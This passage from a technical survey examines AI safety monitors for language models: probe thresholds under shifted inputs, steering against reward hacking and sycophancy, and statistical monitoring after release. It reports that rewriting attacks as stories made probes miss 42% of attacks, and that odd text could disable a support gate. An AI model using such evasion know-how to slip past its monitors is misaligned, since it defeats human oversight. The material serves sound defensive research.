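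On the refusal benchmark, Gao tried a training objective that rewards good ranking only where false firings are below 10%. This made the threshold at the 10% limit more useful even though the AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. The share of refusals caught rose from 78% to 81%, and false firings fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, a version aimed at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%. The experiment was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results.

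#### Thresholds that held

The thresholds for high-stakes prompts and refusals kept their false firing rates within the limits. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the benchmark's training data. On the other 762, the activation monitor's false firing rates were 1.8% and 6.4%, so the overlap does not explain why the rates stayed within the limits. However, this was a mild test of transfer because the new requests came from the same benchmark.

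The audit has a single author and small test sets. The 95% interval around 14 of 75 runs is 11% to 29%, but that whole range is above the certified 8.9%. The AgentDojo test fell short of Gao's minimum of 40 harmful cases. Both agent tests use activations from a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test includes only one kind of attack. Gao doesn't estimate how often activation monitors fail in general, and four benchmarks chosen for their differences couldn't support such an estimate.

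### Longer inputs and longer conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini under a shift they knew about in advance. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, chose each threshold on a separate set of short prompts, and tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The next table gives miss rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from their text. The first two probes have the same design, a weighted average over tokens with learned weights, but the second was also trained on long prompts.

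| Attacks | Weighted average | Same, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Long prompts | 88% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 36% | 29% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 43% | 36% | 42% | 21% |

Two repairs worked for long prompts. Training on them cut the miss rate from 88% to 1%, while the probe fired on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. This multiplied the cost of training by 22, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The other repair was to change how the probe combines tokens. The selected probe, which takes the highest average over any ten-token window, did nearly as well without any long prompts in its training data.

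Kramár and colleagues give error rates at one threshold per probe and no AUROC, so it's often unclear whether a probe's ranking of prompts failed or only its threshold did. This matters for two of the probes described earlier, because length moved the scores of harmless and harmful prompts in the same direction. On long prompts, the plain average hardly fired on anything, harmless or harmful, while the probe that adds up the highest values at single tokens fired on most harmless prompts and on every attack.

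If the threshold was the only thing that failed, a separate threshold for long prompts would fix the problem, since the system can always measure prompt length. This might well help the second probe. The plain average probably has a worse problem, because the surrounding code dilutes the attack's effect on the score. If the code itself makes scores vary by more than that effect, no threshold can reliably detect the attack.

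#### Training on a kind of input is no guarantee

The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and turn malicious over several turns, even though the training data included such attacks. That was three times its miss rate on short prompts. A probe that uses a moving average of the scores missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many attacks as the selected probe, which is one reason to pass uncertain cases to a language model.

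Probes with similar overall error can perform very differently on particular shifts. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, produced one of the probes. An early version had a weighted test error of 2.9%, close to the selected probe's 2.6%. The early version missed 42% of the known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2%. On attacks rewritten as stories, the early version missed 28% and the selected probe missed 42%. A developer choosing between them would need to know which kind of attack to expect.

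A shift in inputs also limits how well a developer can choose among trained probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation prompts. The version that did best on the test prompts was often much better than the one they had kept. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap.

They don't specify which probe Google deployed in Gemini, or its threshold, so the experiments can't supply error rates for the deployed system.

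### The same request in other words

The last two rows of the miss-rate table are both based on the short attacks. For the known jailbreaks, Kramár and colleagues applied published tricks, such as appending a string of characters, to the attacks in the test set. The selected probe then missed fewer attacks, 2.4% instead of 8.6%, presumably because the tricks leave the harmful request in place and add something unusual.

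For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack into a natural part of a narrative, and a language model checked that the response was still harmful. The selected probe's miss rate rose to 42.5%. The two rates correspond to 37 and 183 misses out of 431, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Gemini made only one attempt per attack. The researchers had first built a more elaborate method, in which the attacking model received feedback and tried again, but it did not work much better.

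One explanation is that the probe partly detects how attacks are usually phrased. Gao notes the general concern that probes rely on shortcuts, citing among others *False Sense of Security* (2025), a paper on why probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text directly, also missed more attacks when they were written as stories (20.7% instead of 8.6%). So part of the difficulty comes from the stories themselves and not from the use of a probe.

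These results matter for developers who use synthetic harmful cases to certify a miss rate. On the short attacks, which experts collected and labelled, the selected probe could be certified to miss at most about 11% (with 95% confidence), but it misses about 40% of the rewritten attacks, which make the same requests.

### New subjects and new prompt templates

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied certified thresholds in a related problem in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their models answer a multiple-choice question only when they are confident enough. A model declines to answer when its score, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives its chosen answer, exceeds the threshold. Declining corresponds to an alarm, and a wrong answer corresponds to a harmful unit that gets through. The researchers set thresholds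 so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong.

#### A different mix of difficulty

One experiment calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and tested on a mix with 50% hard and 17% easy questions. Qwen3-4B's error rate then exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of 500 random trials. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so the typical excess was modest, but almost no safety margin remained.

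The 47% overstates the effect of a realistic shift, because the researchers defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold uses. When they measured difficulty by another model's score, the figure was 31%. Without any shift it was 11%, already above the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to small calibration sets. Another likely cause is that their method tests 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. Each trial also measures the error on a few hundred questions, which adds noise.

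#### A different subject

A threshold can also fail by becoming too strict. With a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the questions in ARC Challenge, compared with 70% under a threshold calibrated on ARC Challenge itself. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold. Answering nothing avoids wrong answers, but an alarm with this fault would stop every request.

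Relatively few labelled examples from the new subject were needed to correct the threshold. With 25 examples, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires, Llama still answered no questions. It answered 28% of them with 50 examples, 56% with 100, and 68% with 250. Adding the MMLU-Pro questions to the 250 examples lowered this to 39%, since the old data moved the threshold back towards the value that suited the old distribution.

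#### A different template

Developers often change the instructions that surround a user's question. Salem and colleagues calibrated the threshold for Qwen3-4B on a standard template, then kept it for two other templates.

| Template | Wrong answers, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
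| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Asks for reasoning steps | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

Formal wording made little difference. With the reasoning template, one answer in five was wrong, twice the limit, until the researchers calibrated again.

Their explanation is that the reasoning template makes the model less certain, which raises its scores even for correct answers. That accounts for the smaller share of questions answered, but not for the errors. If the only change were that every score rose, the questions still below the threshold would be the ones on which the model was most confident, and one would expect fewer mistakes among them. The relation between score and error must also have changed, so that answers with the same score were wrong more often.

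Under the reasoning template, the system declined 33% of questions instead of 13%, while its error rate nearly tripled. Someone who tracked only how often the rule fires could mistake the change for greater caution.

An activation depends on all the text before it, so a new template also changes the activations of every later token and can raise or lower a probe's score. The size of the change depends on the probe and the layer, and it can't be predicted from the experiments on answer probabilities. A template that hardly affects a model's confidence could still shift the score of a probe that detects, say, an instructional tone.

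### The same inputs with other settings

A developer can also change how the model runs while the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with twelve combinations of settings, pairing three weight precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures. The temperature divides the model's scores for possible tokens before they become probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top choice.

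Each system returned a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. For MMLU-Pro questions at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same settings. When the threshold came from one of the other eleven combinations of settings, they included it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% at worst.

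Suppose a model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0, and the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 10%. At temperature 1, the second answer has a probability of 12%, so the system keeps it. At temperature 0.5, its probability is 1.8%, so the system drops it. The answers are in the same order at both temperatures, so if the second answer was right, the fixed threshold caused the error rather than the ranking.

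The effect varied widely. With mismatched settings, the average was 82.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and 86.3% on a text-classification task. With precision fixed at 4 bits and results averaged over deployment temperatures, the worst calibration setting for the classification task gave 22% to 89%, depending on the model.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in temperature or in precision is enough by itself to cause such failures, but their averages don't establish this for precision. To isolate the effect of precision, they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5, but the thresholds still came from all eleven other combinations of temperature and precision. Nine of these have a different temperature, and only two differ in precision alone. Temperature could therefore account for most of the drop.

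The two settings affect activations differently. Temperature acts after the last layer, so it doesn't change the activations for a given text. A rule that scores the user's prompt is therefore unaffected. A rule that scores the response is affected only because the model picks different tokens, and the drop from 90% to 64% doesn't measure how large that indirect effect would be.

Changing the precision changes the activations. In Duan's experiments with frozen probes, described earlier, this rarely lowered the AUROC by much, but the AUROC can stay the same even if all the scores shift. Salem and colleagues found error rates below 10% at all three precision levels, but they recalibrated at each level, so their result supports recalibrating rather than keeping a fixed threshold. The effect of precision on a fixed threshold is therefore still mostly unmeasured for activation rules, though it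 would be easy to measure.

One of the remedies carries over to threshold-triggered interventions. Doula and Mühlhäuser compute a threshold for each combination of settings and use the most permissive one, which brought coverage back to 90% in nearly all cases but made the sets of answers larger. A rule that fires on high scores would instead use the highest threshold. Each setting's limit on false firings would still hold, because raising a threshold can't add firings. But in every setting except the one that threshold came from, the rule will miss more harmful units than it would with that setting's own threshold.

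### Directions, rankings and thresholds

The transfer test by Meek and colleagues uses the second design. They took steering directions derived from their programming transcripts and tested them on 400 natural-language examples from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, none of them coding questions. They kept the directions computed from labelled passages unchanged. For the directions found by numerical optimisation, they supplied new model answers suited to the tasks and reran the optimisation.

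The steering reduced reward hacking substantially in the new domain. But the activations there had a different distribution, so the researchers used 91 of the 400 examples to choose new thresholds and strengths, and measured the results on the other 309. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the directions transfer, but none that the thresholds do. The most effective method was again constant steering along an optimised direction, which doesn't use a threshold.

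Meek and colleagues found a similar result when they had the model write short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. The model wrote 20 stories for each of six plots at each steering strength. Constant steering towards hacking made the characters lie more often. Steering away from it made them more honest, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because they seldom lied without steering. A direction computed from programming transcripts therefore had some effect on honesty in fiction, but this test also used steering without a threshold.

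Ninety-one examples are enough to find a setting that works, but they support only a weak guarantee. If all 91 were harmless and the rule fired on none of them, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the false firing rate is at most 3.2%. Even that claim would require using the examples only once, for one rule, and here they were used to tune several methods.

Rankings may generally hold up when the inputs change, even though thresholds don't. One reason is that shifting or stretching all the scores together changes how often a fixed threshold fires but leaves the AUROC the same. The temperature example and the new thresholds for reward hacking both fit this pattern. The reasoning template partly fits it, since the same score with a new threshold could still pick out a third of the questions with few errors among them.

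A shift can also worsen the ranking without changing the false firing rate, which depends only on the scores of harmless units. This happens when harmful units score lower and the scores of harmless units stay the same. Rewriting attacks as stories is a shift of this kind. It raises the miss rate from 9% to 42% but can't affect how often a probe fires on harmless prompts. Unless most of the stories score only just below the threshold, the ranking is worse too.

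Some thresholds also continued to work well, including Gao's limits for high-stakes prompts and refusals. When Kramár and colleagues moved from ordinary requests to short, harmless programming prompts, every probe still fired on fewer than 2% of them. In Duan's fine-tuned models, by contrast, the AUROC itself often fell.

Settling this would require the AUROC before and after a shift and the error rates at the old threshold, all counted in the same unit. Only Gao comes close to providing these. On AgentDojo, the last-token monitor had an AUROC of 0.89 in cross-validation on the training tasks and 0.80 on the test cases. The two figures may be based on different units, but if they are comparable, both the ranking and the threshold's performance got worse.

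## What the intervention does on unfamiliar inputs

The side-effect claim puts an upper bound on s, the share of false firings that do harm, for example by turning a correct answer into a wrong one. False firing rates and miss rates contain no information about s, so the claim needs separate evidence.

### A small average loss can hide a large loss per firing

The drop in a benchmark score is the firing rate times the average loss per firing. Many developers would accept a drop of 0.2 percentage points, but if the rule fired on 1% of the problems, the average loss on those problems is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 points.

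The benchmark may not reveal the loss. Lu and colleagues used 1,400 problems from MMLU Pro. Such a rule would fire on 14 of them, and a 20-point loss in accuracy on those 14 would add about three wrong answers.

### A paired test on the edited units

To measure s, a developer can compare each edited unit with an unedited version of itself:

1. Run the unmodified model on many harmless prompts from the intended population, and log the scores.
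2. Keep the prompts on which the score crosses the threshold. The reasoning behind the non-interference bound shows that the rule would fire on exactly these.
3. Run the model on them again with the rule on, using the same random draws to pick tokens.
4. Have a judge who doesn't know which answer is which rate both, and count how many got worse and how many got better.

Suppose the rule fires on 100 of 10,000 prompts, breaking 24 correct answers and repairing 4 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on those 100 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30, but by only 0.2 points across all 10,000. If accuracy is around 75%, the difference in scores between two separate samples of 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.6 points, so comparing them would probably not detect the loss. A certificate for s should use the 24 broken answers rather than the net loss of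 20, since repairing one person's answer doesn't undo the damage to another's.

To certify with 95% confidence that s is at most 5%, the developer needs 59 independent firings with no broken answers. At a firing rate of 1%, this takes about 5,900 prompts, but only the 59 that trigger the intervention need a second run and a judge.

The result applies to the kinds of input on which the rule fired during the test. An edit that is harmless in a mathematics problem may do damage in a conversation about grief, so the test prompts should come from the same population as the deployment inputs. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Meek and colleagues report a comparison of this kind.

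### The same edit can have opposite effects

Research on constant steering gives good reason to expect s to vary between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. CAA averages the difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then adds the result at one layer. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude, with 250 examples to compute the vector and 500 to test it.

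The vectors worked on average, but on about a third of the test questions they made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Some of the shifts may have been tiny, but random token choice can't explain them, because the researchers compared the model's scores for the two answers directly. Adding the vector raises the projection onto it by the same amount on every question, so controlling a projection exactly doesn't ensure that behaviour moves the intended way.

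Two properties of the training data predicted which datasets would steer well: how closely the individual activation differences agreed in direction with their average, and how well the two groups of activations separated along that direction. A developer can compute both without running the steered model. But both describe a whole dataset and require labelled examples, so a developer can't use them to predict which individual inputs will go wrong or how steering will affect a new kind of input.

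The effect of an edit also depends on its strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths. A language model sorted the 1.4 million responses into those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it in a coherent answer, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. The share of incoherent responses rose steadily with strength in every model. The strength at which responses became incoherent varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

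These failures show up early. A classifier that compared steered and unsteered activations over the first few tokens caught 87% to 93% of the responses that later became incoherent. A developer might use such a classifier to withdraw a bad edit, although Fan and colleagues used it only to search for good steering strengths. They drew all 50 prompts from ordinary instructions, so it's unclear how well the classifier would work on unfamiliar ones.

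### Whether the direction causes the effect

An edit can also change behaviour just by disturbing the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, test for this by comparing a steering vector with other directions, all scaled to disturb the model equally. They use KL divergence to measure how much each edit changes the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts.

Their main test used a CAA vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, on 128 questions. The vector moved scores an average of 4.23 points towards the non-sycophantic answer. Random directions, nearly perpendicular to the vector, moved them 1.12 points, or 26.5% as much. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects that depend on direction should roughly cancel. About a quarter of the vector's effect therefore probably comes from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.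 Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, so a direction's success is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

Luo and colleagues also looked at the worst-affected questions. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so the vector favoured the sycophantic answer on a few questions. By this measure, the vector was not significantly better than any of the three kinds of comparison direction. They caution that they don't know how sensitive this check is, but a claim about side effects depends more on those few questions than on the average.

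Another of their experiments shows how a test can miss harm by leaving out one kind of input. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, which alone would have suggested success, but three got worse when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict users whether or not they were right.

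The results also depended on the scoring method. When three people rated free-form answers, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, with no sign of worse answers for users who were right. Qwen's answers hardly changed.

### Setting a budget for lost capability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, makes the cost of steering part of the choice of strength. For each strength α and each of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), the method compares steered and unsteered answers to the same questions. It then computes a lower confidence bound L on the change in accuracy. A strength is allowed if

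the smallest of the three bounds L(α) ≥ −ε,

where ε is the budget, meaning the largest acceptable loss. Among the allowed strengths, the method picks the one that changes the behaviour most, freezes it, and tests it on new questions.

Raj applied this to CAA in 56 cases, steering four models towards and away from each of seven behaviours. With a loss budget of one percentage point, the method selected only 24 cases for steering. Tests on new questions confirmed the behavioural effect in 23 of these, but confirmed that the loss was within budget in only 9. Both were confirmed in 37.5% of the selected cases with a one-point budget, 72.7% with a three-point budget and 76.8% with a five-point budget.

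Some failures at a tolerance of one percentage point may be noise, as Raj notes. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The net change is zero, but its standard error is 0.5 points, so a bound two standard errors below the estimate is about −1 point.

The budget also protects only the abilities it covers. With the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but larger edits tended to reduce accuracy more. In free-form answers, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score that a language model assigned to the answers, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

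Raj found that steering in random directions had almost no average effect on behaviour, unlike in SteerCheck. The results may differ because Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, which would cancel out any general effect of disturbing the activations.

Constant steering edits every response, so its average loss is also its average loss per firing. A threshold rule edits only the units on which it fires, so a developer would have to compute the same bounds on those units alone.

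### What carries over to caps

All of these results are for constant steering. When a token's projection is e above the threshold, a cap subtracts e·v, the same edit that constant steering with strength −e would make to that token. We should therefore expect a cap's effects to vary between inputs too, and its damage to grow with the size of the edit.

The measured losses don't carry over, because constant steering edits many more tokens. A cap also stops at t, which is a fairly ordinary value if the threshold comes from a percentile, whereas constant steering can push a projection beyond anything in the data. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure about methods that use projection matrices. A cap belongs to the second group, since above the threshold it computes

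h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + t·v,

which removes the whole component along v and puts back a fixed amount. The result can still be an unusual activation. Its projection is ordinary, but the rest of it comes from an input that normally goes with a high projection, and the later layers may never have processed that combination.

A cap's edit also grows with distance past the threshold. The table uses the earlier bell curve with a threshold at the 99th percentile and gives edit sizes in standard deviations of the calibration scores.

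| Change in scores | Firing rate | Average edit per firing | Average edit over all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| Mean up by 1 | 9.2% | 0.47 | 0.043 |
| Mean up by 2 | 37% | 0.69 | 0.257 |
| Spread up by half | 6.0% | 0.65 | 0.039 |

When the mean score rises by two standard deviations, the cap fires 37 times as often and total editing rises 76-fold. A paired test on calibration inputs would mostly measure small edits. An input that scores five standard deviations above the threshold gets an edit about 15 times the calibration average, and the test probably contained no input like it.

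Some unfamiliar inputs score low, and a cap does not edit them. Among the inputs it does edit, those that score furthest beyond the calibration scores get the largest edits. A developer could set a maximum edit size, but the range claim would then fail for any projection that exceeds the threshold by more than that maximum.

### Weakening the edit on unfamiliar prompts

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, take the opposite approach. Their method, COBRAS, turns activations towards examples of a desired behaviour and away from examples of an undesired one. A "support gate" weakens the steering when a prompt is unlike those examples:

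1. Take the activation at the last token of the prompt. Add up its closeness to the desired examples, with a weight for each example, and do the same for the undesired ones. The product of the two sums is the prompt's support.
2. Find R, the share of a set of reference prompts that have more support than the new prompt.
3. Multiply the steering strength by g = min(1, (1 − R)/(1 − C)), where C is a setting called coverage.

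With C = 0.8, steering has full strength up to R = 0.8 and half strength at R = 0.9. Steering is off if the new prompt has less support than every reference prompt. The method computes g once and keeps it for the whole response, so g can't adjust if the response drifts.

If the new prompt is exchangeable with n reference prompts, the gate switches steering off completely with probability at most 1/(n + 1), by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. This guarantee requires that the reference prompts were not used to construct the support score. The truthfulness tests used the same questions as reference prompts and to construct the score, so the guarantee is only approximate there.

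Dalili and colleagues fitted the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then tested other abilities. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, and the other two columns give accuracy.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
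| COBRAS without a gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS with the support gate (C = 0.8) | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |
| CAA without a gate | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| CAA with a distance gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |

Without a gate, COBRAS destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve math problems. Adding the support gate restored that ability and kept most of the gain in truthfulness.

The gate restored scores on GSM8K and MMLU mainly by switching the steering off. With C = 0.7, it kept an average of 7% of the steering strength on GSM8K and none on MMLU, so the restored scores are not evidence that a weakened edit is safe. It kept 50% on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, where raising C from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 60.3%. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts also included five worked examples, unlike the reference prompts, so the gate may have responded partly to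 their format.

The distance gate in the last row is a simpler version that uses only the distance to the 32nd-nearest undesired example. Its results can change sharply with the reference percentile. When Dalili and colleagues combined it with COBRAS and raised the percentile from 98 to 99.5, GSM8K accuracy fell from 47.5% to 11.6%. They had calibrated the distances on questions with answers but applied the gate to prompts without answers. On that scale, the typical TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile and the typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, which left little room for a threshold between them. On Mistral-7B, GSM8K accuracy was the same at both settings, but most of the benefit on TruthfulQA was lost at the 98th percentile (42.7%, against 59.5% at the looser setting).

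#### The cost of withdrawing protection

A support gate is most justified when steering is meant to improve ordinary answers. There is little evidence that the edit helps far from the examples, and the GSM8K result shows how much damage it can do.

Weakening an edit meant to prevent harm can be dangerous on unfamiliar inputs, because attacks are often unfamiliar too. An attacker might switch off the protection by adding strange text to a prompt, without having to hide the harmful request. Dalili and colleagues tested the gate only with steering for truthfulness, not against attacks. A cap with a support gate would also lose its range guarantee, since it would reduce an excess of p − t only to (1 − g)(p − t).

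Which risk is greater depends on how many of the unfamiliar units that trigger the rule are harmful. Call this share ω. With q and s as before, but now for unfamiliar inputs, keeping the edit prevents more harm than it causes if

ω(1 − q) > (1 − ω)s.

If the edit prevents 60% of harmful outcomes and damages 5% of harmless units, it is worth keeping when ω exceeds 7.7%. If preventing one harmful outcome is worth ten damaged answers, the break-even point drops to 0.8%. A developer will rarely know q or s for unfamiliar inputs. Attackers can also raise ω once they learn that unfamiliar prompts get weaker protection.

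Low support could instead trigger a different response, such as stopping the output or passing the prompt to a more expensive model, as Kramár and colleagues did with uncertain probe scores. This would avoid both applying an untested edit and giving an unprotected answer, but it would add checks on familiar prompts. If the rule forwards every prompt with less support than 99% of the reference prompts, about 1% of familiar prompts will need the second check.

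## Checking the guarantee after release

A developer can check some claims after release without labelling any data. Recomputing the projection after each edit tests the range claim. Counting the conversations in which the rule fires gives φ, the quantity in the non-interference bound, so the developer can keep that bound up to date with almost no extra work.

Measuring the false firing rate, the miss rate and the side-effect rate requires labels, because all three depend on which units are harmful. A count of firings still puts an upper limit on the false firing rate, because false firings are a subset of all firings. If the overall firing rate is r and a share π of units is harmful, the false firing rate f is at most r/(1 − π). For example, if a rule fires on 0.5% of conversations and at most 10% of all conversations are harmful, its false firing rate is at most 0.56%. The count puts no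 upper limit on the miss rate, because a missed harmful unit looks the same in the logs as a harmless one that the rule let through.

### A steady firing rate can hide a failing rule

In this invented example, the firing rate is exactly the same six months after release.

| Of 100,000 conversations | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct firings | 800 | 1,200 |
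| Misses | 200 | 1,800 |
| False firings | 990 | 590 |
| All firings | 1,790 | 1,790 |

Harmful requests have become more common, and users have learned to word them so that they score lower, so the miss rate has risen from 20% to 60%. Harmless requests have become more routine, which has lowered the false firing rate from 1% to 0.6%, and the two changes cancel out in the total.

Reviewing the conversations where the rule fired would make its performance look even better, because the share of correct firings has risen from 45% to 67%. Missed harm has grown ninefold, but detecting that requires labels on conversations where the rule did not fire.

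### Labelling both sides of the threshold

A sampling plan therefore needs random samples from both groups. It helps to split the unfired conversations by score, because those just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful. For the traffic at release, a plan and its results might look like this:

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
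| Fired | 1,790 | 200 | 90 | 806 |
| Not fired, score just below the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 120 |
| Not fired, lower score | 93,210 | 5,000 | 4 | 75 |

Each estimate is the share found harmful multiplied by the size of the group. The estimated miss rate is (120 + 75) / (806 + 120 + 75), or about 19%. The last group accounts for four fifths of the labelling and still contributes the most uncertainty. Finding four harmful conversations in 5,000 is compatible with 20 to 190 in the whole group, and that range alone puts the miss rate between 15% and 28%.

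Checking conversations where the intervention did not fire takes more labels, because nearly all of them are labeled "harmless". The developer needs about 120 labels to estimate the number of correct firings with a standard error of 10%. Estimating the number of misses with the same precision takes about 49,000 labels on randomly chosen conversations where the intervention did not fire.

Fired units are easier to find but harder to label, because the developer hasn't seen what the model would have done without the rule. Someone has to run the unmodified model from the point where the rule first fired and label its answer. Labelling the edited answer as well gives the residual rate q and the side-effect rate s, as in the paired test before release. In a long conversation, the comparison has to stop at the first edited response, because the user's later messages responded to it.

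### Testing by betting

Labels arrive over months, and a developer will want to check them as they come in. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level every month on new data gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Timans and colleagues avoid this with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the error rate exceeds its certified limit ε. Let z be 1 if a labelled unit is an error and 0 if it isn't. After t labels the gambler has

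M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where λ is the size of each bet, between 0 and 1/ε, chosen before the label is known. If the true rate is at most ε, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The probability that M_t *ever* reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For δ = 5%, the developer can check the product after every label, for years, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

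Suppose the certificate puts the false firing rate at 1% or less, and the true rate has risen to 3%. The best fixed bet is λ = 2.02. With this bet, each false firing triples the product and each harmless conversation that passes multiplies it by 0.98. The logarithm of the product grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

per conversation, and it has to reach ln 20 = 3.0. Dividing gives about 230 independent harmless conversations. (The true average is nearer 260, because the firing that ends the test usually carries the product well past 20.) A bad run ends the test sooner, and four false firings in the first 72 conversations would be enough.

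By the same calculation, testing the miss rate is slow when harm is rare. The developer needs about 67 harmful units to tell a miss rate of 20% from a certified 10%. If 1% of conversations are harmful, the developer would have to label about 6,700 randomly sampled conversations to find that many.

#### Choosing the bets

A fixed bet works well only near the rate it was designed for. The bet of 2.02 needs about 85 conversations to reject the certificate when the true rate is 5%, but about 1,500 when it is 2%. At 1.5%, the product tends to shrink even though the certificate is false.

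Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet as labels come in:

λ = (μ̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the labels so far. The bet is zero while μ̂ is below the limit, and it can't exceed half of the permitted maximum. The formula approximates the bet that makes the product grow fastest, but the approximation is poor for rare errors. At a true rate of 3% it settles at about 0.68, and detection takes about 340 conversations by the calculation that gave 230 above.

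#### What the test assumes

The guarantee against false alarms requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a label after every decision, but not independent units or any knowledge of how the inputs will shift.

The claim under test, however, requires the error rate to stay within the limit at every step, given everything that has happened before. If nearly all of one user's harmless conversations trigger the rule, the rate exceeds the limit during that user's visit and an alarm counts as correct, even if the long-run average is far below the limit.

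The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the guarantee still holds. Timans and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects a persistent violation, but detection takes longer when the shift comes late. Suppose the false firing rate is 0.5% for the first 1,000 conversations and then jumps to 3%. With the fixed bet, the product has typically shrunk to less than a millionth by the jump, and it needs more than 1,000 further conversations to recover. The adjusted bet avoids most of those losses, but betting resumes only about 250 conversations after the jump, when the overall mean exceeds 1%.

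One remedy is to use only the most recent labels, as Timans and colleagues do in their experiments, though they warn that this makes false alarms more likely. If the product covers only a moving window, the theorem no longer applies as stated, because each new window is another chance for a false alarm. To keep the guarantee, a developer can start a new product each month and require it to reach 240 instead of 20. The chance of a false alarm in a year is then still at most 5%, and detecting a rate of 3% takes about 420 conversations.

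#### Experiments

Timans and colleagues tested the method on three shifts, each time with a limit of 10% on the error rate and on the chance of a false alarm. In one, images of house numbers gradually replaced images of the everyday objects that a classifier had learned, and the system had to flag the house numbers. In another, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images had to label land use in images from the following five years. The last used sensor data from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out.

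The betting product was compared with simpler monitors, including one that raises an alarm when the running average of the errors exceeds the limit. The running-average monitor reacted fastest but raised too many false alarms. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, the betting product had the shortest delays.

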